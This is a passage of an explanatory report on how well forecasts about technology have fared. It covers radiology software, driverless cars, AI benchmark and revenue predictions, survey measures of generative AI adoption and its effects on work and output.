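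American hospitals and clinics performed about 93 million CT examinations in 2023, roughly 30% more than in 2007. An ageing population needs more scans. Doctors also order more when results come back quickly, so software that speeds up reading may create work for radiologists.

A radiologist who signs a report is responsible for any mistakes in it. If a hospital replaced the radiologist with software, the hospital or the software company would have to take on that responsibility, and few companies have offered to. American law also requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, so even perfect software could not read one alone.

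Payment can affect adoption more than accuracy does. In 2002, Medicare began paying extra for the use of an older kind of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and by 2008 American clinics used it on about three quarters of them. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared mammograms read with and without the software and found no improvement in accuracy. A forecaster could have correctly predicted rapid adoption while wrongly expecting better diagnosis. Hospitals receive no additional fee for using most newer tools, so the tools have to pay for themselves by saving time.

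Agarwal and colleagues gave 180 radiologists predictions from software that was more accurate than most of them. On average, the radiologists' diagnoses did not improve, because they gave the predictions too little weight. The experiment took place outside their normal work, and people may learn to use such tools better with practice, but the result is a reason not to assume that a person using a program will combine the skills of both.

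### Two ways to be early

The executives' predictions were too early because driverless cars took longer to develop than they expected. A taxi company saves the driver's wage only when the car can handle almost every situation, and a car that can handle 95% of them still needs a driver. Radiology software was useful long before it could do the whole job, so hospitals had products within a few years but still needed radiologists.

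The difference between driving and radiology is smaller than it looks, because driving also turned out to involve work beyond the main task. Waymo pays people about $20 to shut doors that passengers leave open, and remote staff advise cars when the software can't determine what to do. If a car averaging 15 miles an hour requested help every five miles, and each request took a minute, one person could look after 20 cars, which would still save a lot of labor. But many requests can come at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for confirmation that some cars blocked intersections while they waited.

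The two cases call for different corrections. Adding a few years to Ford's date would have been reasonable in 2016, although no later date would have proved right, because Ford gave up. Adding ten years to Hinton's date would not have helped a hospital decide how many radiologists to train. The hospital needed to know how the rest of radiologists' work, the fees and the number of scans would change, which it could not have learned from improvements in the software.

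## Forecasts made about AI since 2021

The carmakers of the 2010s expected their software to improve much faster than it did. Most people who have made forecasts about AI since 2021 have instead underestimated what AI models would be able to do and how much customers would pay for them. Their clearest overestimates were about how governments, political campaigns and the public would react.

### What AI models can do

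In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he had joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its members are AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. Todd expected the best model to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but a model scored 53% at the end of 2025. Most of the panel expected even less than Todd did.

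Todd blames two mistakes. He often assumed a rate of progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He also thought in percentage points, although going from 2% to 4% on such a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve that passes through 2% at the end of 2024 and 40% at the end of 2025 reaches about 90% in September 2026, while a straight line through the same points reaches only about 67%. The jump to 94% was therefore close to the logistic trend.

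The largest error concerned famous open problems in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey led by Katja Grace, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Their median date for AI solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's models solved one of these, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's account of where the method came from, which affects the credit but not the date. The median forecast was about 28 years too late.

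LEAP's experts expected such a result sooner, but their question was also easier, because it counted AI that only gave mathematicians substantial help. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gives a 60% chance by 2040. The panel's figure for 2027 was 10%, and Todd's was 7%. One early success does not prove those probabilities wrong. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who predicted the result, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

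Dates from such surveys also change a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. The wording of the question matters even more. Researchers asked in 2023 when machines could take over every occupation, a very similar question, gave a median of 2116.

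Forecasters who predicted test scores for a fixed date did much better. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest recruited 421 people through social media and its newsletter and asked them to predict the best AI scores on five tests at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI checked the predictions together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
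|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced during the survey that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score beat the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. People who answered later knew about o3 and gave higher forecasts.

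Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Even so, the respondents did not overestimate progress on most of the tests. Those who expected such machines earliest were about as accurate as the rest.

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the most cautious, AI experts as somewhat less so, and company leaders as slightly too optimistic. Tichy found a similar order in Germany and Austria, where people closer to a technology were more hopeful about it. This time the hopeful people were more accurate. But the gap between experts and superforecasters may be small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, including AI, and found no significant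 difference between them. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, although the formula had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, scored her ten forecasts for 2026. She had given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, so she expected about five successes. By mid-August AI had managed two or three of the easier tasks, including solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had also arguably managed one of the harder tasks, producing mathematics worthy of a top journal. But Cotra had seen no AI organise a child's birthday party, and AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding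 with 100 guests.

Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She left much of the grading to two AI models. One of them at first passed a video task, but neither could then find a convincing example of it.

Many of these forecasts are not yet due, so we can already tell if they were too cautious, but not if they were too early. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because its respondents predicted scores for a single date that has now passed. It is the fairest of these tests, and it suggests only a slight tendency to underestimate progress.

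### Use, revenue and public concern

Adoption forecasts were also too low. Most LEAP members expected AI to assist with 4% of work in the United States at the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, over 40% higher, though they were right that the share would still be small. Todd's range included the actual figure. The median LEAP expert expects AI to assist with 18% of working hours by 2030. Rising from 5.7% to 18% in five years would take a growth rate of about 0.26 a year on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, roughly twice the rate at which electric motors spread through American factories.

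Revenue forecasts missed by more. The AI Digest respondents had to forecast annualised revenue, which is the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve.

| What people forecast | Who | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
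| The leading AI companies, end of 2026 | Todd | $225 billion | Not yet due, possibly too high |

Part of the first error came from the starting figure that the survey's organisers gave respondents, $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's sales in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced about $22 billion. The low starting figure therefore explains about 40% of the gap, and the rest is growth that the respondents did not expect. Even Cotra, one of the best forecasters in the group, predicted about $17 billion, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been much too pessimistic about revenue and somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks.

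Todd's forecast is the main exception. If he meant the same two companies as the superforecasters, their revenue would have to grow by nearly 18% a month from July to reach $225 billion in December. The figure was within the range he thought possible, but he says this is the one forecast where he may have been too optimistic.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of how widely AI is used because it also rises when a few customers spend much more. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the annualised revenue of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, at over $2.5 billion, about five times its level in September 2025. Companies that employ programmers can spend heavily on such a tool while most offices hardly use AI. A forecaster could therefore greatly underestimate revenue and still be nearly right about the share of work that AI assists.

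Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected public concern to grow faster than it did. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Some had expected more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety worries would alarm people. In its review, Epoch AI says this resembles the tendency economists see in technologists to overrate the importance of their own technology. Forecasts of economic effects were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in output or employment by now, and there has been none.

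### Detailed scenarios

A scenario is harder to score than a survey answer because each event in it depends on the ones before it. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might take over AI research during 2027 and then surpass people at almost everything. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later because of a long tail of possible delays.

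Daniel Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded its own forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compares how fast each quantity moved with its pace in the scenario. For example, the leading company's valuation in the scenario reaches $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, or roughly a third of the forecast pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly above the forecast, at about $20 billion against $18 billion.

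Together the quantities moved at about 65% of the forecast pace, so a year of progress in the scenario took about a year and a half. The forecast was therefore too fast, though the error was small in months. The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined the predictions. They averaged across categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The graders also found an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. The length of programming task that AI could handle grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model behind it.

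The lowest score, 17% of the forecast pace, was for how much AI speeds up software research. Critics on the blog Second Thoughts highlighted this score because the other measures were mostly test scores and data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that nobody can observe this speed-up directly, and that the score was low mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up as of April 2025. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the team had overestimated how useful AI already was when they wrote the scenario.

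In August 2026 the group published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which gave a new grade of 70 to 90% of the forecast pace. The group had dropped its old predictions about test scores in mid-2025, one of the scenario's worst early misses, so some of the improvement may come from the changed list. It named public concern about AI as its biggest error. It also admitted that China had probably not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, as the scenario said it would. The revenue forecast, by contrast, was now far too low. The group expected the largest company to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, which Todd compares with about $65 billion at Anthropic.

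The group's dates for the main events moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. From this, the group calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the boldest of them had put the chance of such a speed-up by that date below 4%. METR's estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The takeover of AI research that gives the scenario its title has not happened yet, so nobody can score that forecast.

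Kokotajlo had made similar forecasts in August 2021, more than a year before the launch of ChatGPT, in an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". Collier (2026) reviewed the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had correctly expected chatbots to earn large revenues in 2023, models to write notes to themselves before answering, groups of AI agents to check one another's work, and AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He had expected American limits on chip sales to China in 2024, two years after they began.

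Kokotajlo's worst forecast was about propaganda. He expected widespread AI persuasion and censorship to split Americans into separate online worlds, with liberals and conservatives using different technology. Little of this happened. He still thinks the methods would work, so he may have been right about what AI could do and wrong about how eagerly governments and campaigns would use it. He also says the effect might be large but hidden, which would make the forecast very hard to refute.

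Kokotajlo also expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but most opened late and the shortage got worse. Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo replied that this was a myth, and that he had "slightly underestimated" AI's spread through society. He had expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and there are now more than a billion. He had also expected no effect on economic growth and no self-driving cars, which was too cautious given Waymo's robotaxis.

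His reply defends him well against the charge that he overestimated use, but Collier had asked about building things. The chip factories are one example that supports her view, but the essay contains too few other forecasts about construction to settle the matter. The essay is also one person's work, and Collier chose to review it after its successes had made it well known. Many essays from 2021 with bad forecasts have had no such review.

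### What company leaders promised

Company leaders were the only group that Todd found too optimistic. He estimates that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. By August 2026 it had settled five prominent claims and found only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Hinton's forecast about radiologists and three forecasts by heads of AI companies.

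| Claim | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI will be writing 90% of code | Three to six months | Missed for software in general; by late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Programming agents sold well, but general-purpose agents struggled to find users |
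| Elon Musk of xAI, 2024: AI will be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Not by then |

The two verdicts differ partly because the Ledger counts hits and Todd estimates delays. If something predicted within six months happens after 18, the Ledger records a miss and Todd records a one-year delay, although the wait was three times as long as predicted. Five claims is also a very small sample. A group whose claims came true anywhere from about 1% to 70% of the time could plausibly produce one hit in five. The Ledger's editors say they log the loudest predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most.

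Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce, so under Mullins's rules his statement would not count as a forecast. Amodei's forecast was about a share of all code, which measures adoption rather than capability. For it to come true, millions of programmers in banks, hospitals and government offices would have had to change how they worked within six months. Even programmers at AI companies took longer than that, though they had the best tools, the strongest reasons to use them and colleagues who could fix them.

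Leaders also have a commercial interest in early dates, which attract investors and staff. They can still be right, and on the mathematics problem Schmidt was much closer than the researchers. But their most important forecasts have not yet been settled. *AI 2027* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, within about five years of early 2025. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* gives Musk's date as the end of 2026.

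LEAP's members expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, a June 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expects AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050, assuming this happens this century. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047. Both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

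## How fast generative AI has come into use

Most recent forecasts of AI use were too low, though it is hard to say how much people use AI now. Most published figures are sound, but they range from 6% to almost 90% because researchers count different things, such as people, workers, firms or hours.

### Four ways to count

The best American evidence on individuals comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64. In August 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming added questions about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. Employed people answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a similar one about use outside the job. Anyone who answers yes to either question counts as a user.

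The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results in FRED, its online database. The share of users rose from 44.6% in August 2024 to 61.8% in May 2026 (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). Over the same period, use on the job rose from 33.3% to 45.2% (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, workers estimate that they used generative AI for 6.3% of all working hours in spring 2026.

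The main source on firms' use of AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers all kinds of AI. The latest figures are in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which the consultancy Kent Applied reproduces the Census data.

| Unit | What counts as use | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for any purpose | 61.8%, May 2026 |
| Workers | Generative AI for their job | 45.2%, May 2026 |
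| Firms | Any AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0%, to 1 November 2026 |
| Firms | Any AI in producing goods or services in the past two weeks | About 10%, autumn 2025 |
| Working hours | Hours that generative AI assisted | 6.3%, spring 2026 |

The figure for production is a year old because the Census Bureau stopped asking that question in November 2025. The new question is whether a firm uses AI "in any of its business functions", and the new wording raised measured use almost immediately from about 10% of firms to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that the old question missed most office work. Among European firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales and only 21% for production.

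The narrow question misled people about the trend as well as the level. In September 2025 an investment firm, Apollo, published a chart of the Census data that seemed to show large companies using AI less. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart and found that use among firms with at least 250 employees had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October. The Bureau changed the wording again in October, after an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The change made little difference to the share of firms using AI, which went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%.

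### Why one month gives both 78% and 17%

In November 2025, American adoption of AI was 78% by one survey and 17% by another. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared the surveys for the Federal Reserve. The Atlanta Fed asked executives whether their firms used AI and weighted the answers by number of employees, so its 78% is the share of the workforce whose employer used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. The Census Bureau counted all firms equally, whatever their size, and found that 17% of them used AI.

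The measured rate of AI adoption depends on whether firms are counted equally or weighted by employment, because firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. If all of those firms used AI and no smaller firm did, adoption would be 0.9% by firm and 56% by employment.

Allen thinks differences of this kind probably explain most of the gap between the surveys, but the Census data suggest they explain only a small part of the gap between the two surveys of firms. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 working paper, Kathryn Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, which raised the share from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' figure. Some of the remaining gap may come from executives who feel pressure to report that they use AI. About a tenth of Census respondents say they do not know whether their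 firm uses it.

Commercial figures tend to be higher still. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists a McKinsey survey from May and June in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of them worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, a payments company, found that 55.9% of its American business customers paid for AI in September 2026, when the Census figure was about 24%. Ramp's data don't cover free tools, so they may undercount use among its customers, but those customers are not typical firms.

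Surveys of workers agree more closely with one another. In February 2026, a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees found that 50% used AI at work, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), and the Real-Time Population Survey put the figure for generative AI alone at 43%. Only 13% of the employees Gallup polled used AI daily.

### Many users, few hours

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which ones generative AI regularly helped with. The share of workers using it was at least 20% in more than 80% of occupations and for about 40% of tasks. But the share was above 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks, and above 70% for none. The researchers call this "widespread but shallow".

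The highest rate of generative AI use for any task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Usage was 81% among computer programmers, 80% among chief executives and 8% among receptionists. No worker in the sample used it to collect biological specimens from patients or to drive trucks.

The share of working hours assisted by AI rose by about half between the winter of 2024–25 and spring 2026, from 4.1% to 6.3%. Most of the increase came from more workers using AI. The share who had used it in the previous week rose by 40 to 50% over roughly the same period, to 39%. The FRED Blog attributes part of the increase to existing users relying on AI more, but Bick and colleagues found that the average user's weekly hours with AI at work had stayed flat.

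Use within firms is similarly narrow. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Census Bureau's list. Firms predicted their own adoption well, at least over six months. They expected the share using AI to reach 22% by about mid-2026, and it was 21.7% at the end of June.

### Against the personal computer and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming compared the adoption of generative AI with that of earlier technologies by counting the years from each one's first mass-market product. For personal computers this was the IBM PC in 1981, and for generative AI it was ChatGPT in November 2022. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that nearly 40% of adults were using generative AI by August 2024. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the PC had reached 20% after three, the earliest point researchers could measure.

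Generative AI's lead over the PC was smaller at work. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* compares 28% of workers using AI after two years with 25% using computers after three. In their working paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming said AI had spread at work as fast as the PC. In the version published in 2026, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they said it had spread faster. Their estimates had risen by then, and the figure for work in August 2024 is now 33%.

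The gap has widened since. Three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, 45% of workers used generative AI. In government surveys, the share of workers using a computer was about 37% in 1989 and did not pass 45% until about 1993, twelve years after the IBM PC came out. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, generative AI has spread through American jobs at a growth rate of about 0.3 a year, compared with about 0.10 for computers and 0.12 for electric motors in factories.

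These comparisons depend on the start date, since there were personal computers before IBM's and generative AI before ChatGPT. The table shows the time from three kinds of start date to the earliest survey of each technology at work, when 25% of workers used computers (1984) and 33% used generative AI (August 2024).

| Start of the count | Personal computer | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| First mass-market success | IBM PC, 1981: 3 years | ChatGPT, 2022: under 2 years |
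| Earlier product | Apple II, 1977: 7 years | OpenAI's GPT-3, 2020: 4 years |
| Research breakthrough | Xerox Alto, 1973: 11 years | Transformer design for neural networks, 2017: 7 years |

Generative AI spread faster in every row. It looks slower only if the two counts start at different stages, such as the 2017 research for AI and the 1981 product for computers. The conclusion that AI spread faster than the PC is therefore fairly safe, but the size of its lead is less certain. Epoch AI noted in *After the ChatGPT Moment* that newer technologies have generally spread faster than older ones, so some of AI's lead over a product from 1981 was to be expected.

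The larger problem with the comparison is the difference in price. The cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, more than $5,000 in today's money, and came without a monitor or a disk drive. ChatGPT was free and ran on phones and computers that most Americans already owned. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in 2025 that the comparison ignores both price and how many hours people use each technology. They thought that a measure accounting for both could show that generative AI has spread much more slowly than the PC did.

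This is a good objection to using the comparison to measure how much people value AI, since trying a free website shows much less commitment than buying a computer. It is a weaker objection to using the comparison to forecast when people will have access. People already had the phones and computers, and the next AI product that runs on them will have the same advantage. Products that need new machines, such as driverless cars, will not.

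### Effects on work, pay and output

Generative AI saved an estimated 2.2% of all working hours in spring 2026, up from 1.4% in late 2024, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. The figures are based on workers who used generative AI in the past week and estimated how many more hours they would have needed without it. The 2026 figure equals about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. If workers had spent all of the time saved producing more, AI would have added about half a percentage point a year to growth in output per hour, compared with about 0.2 points a year from computing equipment in the early 1990s.

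The actual contribution is probably smaller, because people are poor judges of the time they save. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved since, but that does not make people's estimates more reliable.

Workers may also keep the time that generative AI saves them. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), based on a representative survey of Korean workers, estimates that users saved 3.8% of their time. Most of this became leisure on the job, as workers did the same amount of work at a gentler pace. They were better off, but their employers got no extra output.

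The way people work can change without a change in their pay or hours. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment with Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into office software. Regular users cut the time they spent on e-mail by more than 3.5 hours a week. The average drop was 1.3 hours among everyone who got access, including people who rarely opened it. There was some evidence that users finished documents 5 to 25% faster.

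The same paper cites a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and working hours. They found no measurable effect on either and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%, though chatbots were common in the occupations they studied. However, the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the tools were much weaker, and recorded hours don't change when a worker finishes early but stays at the desk.

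*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, but about nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Some firms may still be in the early dip of the J-curve, when reorganising hides the gains.

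*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports Census answers from the winter of 2025–26, in which 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change. These are probably percentages of firms that use AI, not of all firms, because two years earlier 5.4% reported a change when only about 5% of firms used AI. The figures count firms, not jobs, so a large cut at one big employer would barely change them.

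Some evidence points to job losses among young workers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. "Exposed" in such studies means that researchers predict AI could do much of the work, or that chatbot logs contain many similar requests. Bick and colleagues doubt that either measure reliably shows how much workers use AI. Exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on the score, and clerical jobs tended to have high scores but low use. The new survey data make it possible to check whether the losses are largest in the occupations where workers use AI most, as they should be if AI caused them.

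Using AI has not yet had a large effect on national output or employment, as Todd's review noted, but building it has had a more visible effect. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $412 billion in 2025, or 1.31% of American GDP. Some of that spending was unrelated to AI, and spending on imported chips does not add to American GDP. But a forecast that AI would raise GDP could be right for now because of spending on data centres, even if no customer had become more productive.

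### Is AI a normal technology?

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products from them and getting people to adopt those products. They argue that adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and rules can change. A better model doesn't shorten the time a hospital needs to test a product, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Like Paul David, they use the electrification of factories as an example. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

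The AI Futures Project replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" that AI is already spreading unusually fast, citing how quickly ChatGPT gained users and how many professionals use such tools. One reader objected that user counts favour recent products because the world's population has grown, though this makes little difference when comparing products from the past 20 years. Another pointed out that the post's figure of 76% for doctors using ChatGPT in clinical decisions came from a survey of doctors who already used such tools.

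A third reader argued that safety depends on how soon AI agents control real processes, not on how many people use a chatbot. The reader still had to sign some documents in pen and fax them, four decades after the people involved had started using e-mail. None of the four measures of use shows when AI agents gain that control, because a worker who asks a chatbot to improve a letter and a firm that lets AI approve loans without review both count as users.

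The AI Futures Project's more important argument is that future AI could supply the labour that adoption requires, so adoption would speed up as AI improved. Factory owners had to wait for engineers and toolmakers to learn how to redesign factories around electric motors. An AI that could do skilled office work, by contrast, might itself read a firm's manuals, write the software to connect its systems and train its staff. Rules and lack of trust would still be obstacles, as they have been for radiology software and driverless cars.

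Evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would include large productivity gains within a few years at firms that had changed little else, or hospitals and banks quickly handing whole processes to AI. Evidence against the AI Futures Project would be firms still adopting AI at the old pace once it could do the work of adoption itself. Both views are hard to refute with data from 2026, because Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is about decades and allows for a few years of fast growth, while the AI Futures Project's is about AI that doesn't exist yet and is compatible with a few years of shallow use.

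Some of the data still support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Models improved greatly between late 2024 and spring 2026, but the average user's weekly hours with AI at work did not rise. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, because better models do not by themselves change how people organise their work. Low use in jobs that involve care or safety also fits their view. Bick and colleagues suggest that liability may limit use in those jobs, and that data rules may do the same for clerical work.

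Hours of use are a poor measure of AI that works alone, though. A programmer who spends five minutes giving an agent a task may report only those five minutes, even if the agent works all afternoon. The survey also misses AI that people do not notice, such as automatic suggestions in a word processor. The AI Futures Project's case is strongest in software, where programmers at the AI companies and their customers have taken up AI agents quickly. But software companies have the staff to install these tools and face few rules about using them, so other industries may not adopt them as quickly.

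Output would be a better test than hours. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, less than half a percentage point a year. A gain several times that size by 2029 would be strong evidence against the view that AI is a normal technology, especially if it reached industries such as health care and banking.

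## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Forecasters have been too hopeful about some technologies and too cautious about others, and they have made both mistakes about AI. The table lists fifteen forecasts and their outcomes. The error is in years for forecasts that gave a date, and a ratio for those that gave an amount for a fixed year.

| Forecast | Kind | Who made it | Direction | Rough size of error |
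|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions and social changes, 1964 | All three kinds | RAND's expert panels | Mixed | 22 events 7.5 years earlier than forecast on average; 39 at least 18 years overdue |
| 100 innovations by 2000 | Mostly capability | Kahn and Wiener | Too fast | About 45% arrived; they probably expected 90% or more |
| Computer chess champion by 1967 | Capability | Simon and Newell | Too fast | 30 years |
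| A motor on every small machine "soon", 1904 | Adoption | An engineer, Dunn | Too fast | 10 years or more |
| A screen on the office desk by 1995 | Adoption | Pake of Xerox | About right | None |
| A million Picturephones by 1980 | Adoption | AT&T executives | Too fast | A few hundred in use |
| US mobile subscribers in 2000 | Adoption | Consultants and a phone company | Too slow | 12 to 13 years |
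| A billion internet users by 2000 | Adoption | Negroponte | Too fast | 5 years |
| US nuclear capacity in 2000, forecast in 1972 | Adoption | Atomic Energy Commission | Too fast | 8 to 15 times too high |
| World solar capacity in 2030 | Adoption | International Energy Agency | Too slow | 14 years |
| Self-driving cars for everyone by 2017 | Adoption | Google's co-founder | Too fast | At least 9 years |
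| Software outdoes radiologists by 2021 | Capability and impact | Hinton | Too fast | At least 5 years |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Capability | AI researchers, 2024 | Too slow | 28 years |
| AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025 | Adoption | AI Digest's respondents | Too slow | Half the actual figure |
| Public concern about AI at the end of 2025 | Impact | The same people | Too fast | 3 times too high |

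Adoption forecasts were wrong in both directions. The three that were too slow were about mobile phones, solar panels and AI services, which people could already buy and which were quickly getting cheaper or better. The forecasters seem to have been thinking of the products as they were at the time. Several of the forecasts that were too fast were about machines that nobody had built yet, such as a champion chess program or a driverless car.

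Nuclear reactors and electric motors are exceptions to this pattern. Reactors already worked when the Atomic Energy Commission made its forecasts, but they became more expensive. Electric motors worked and were getting cheaper, but factory owners had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit.

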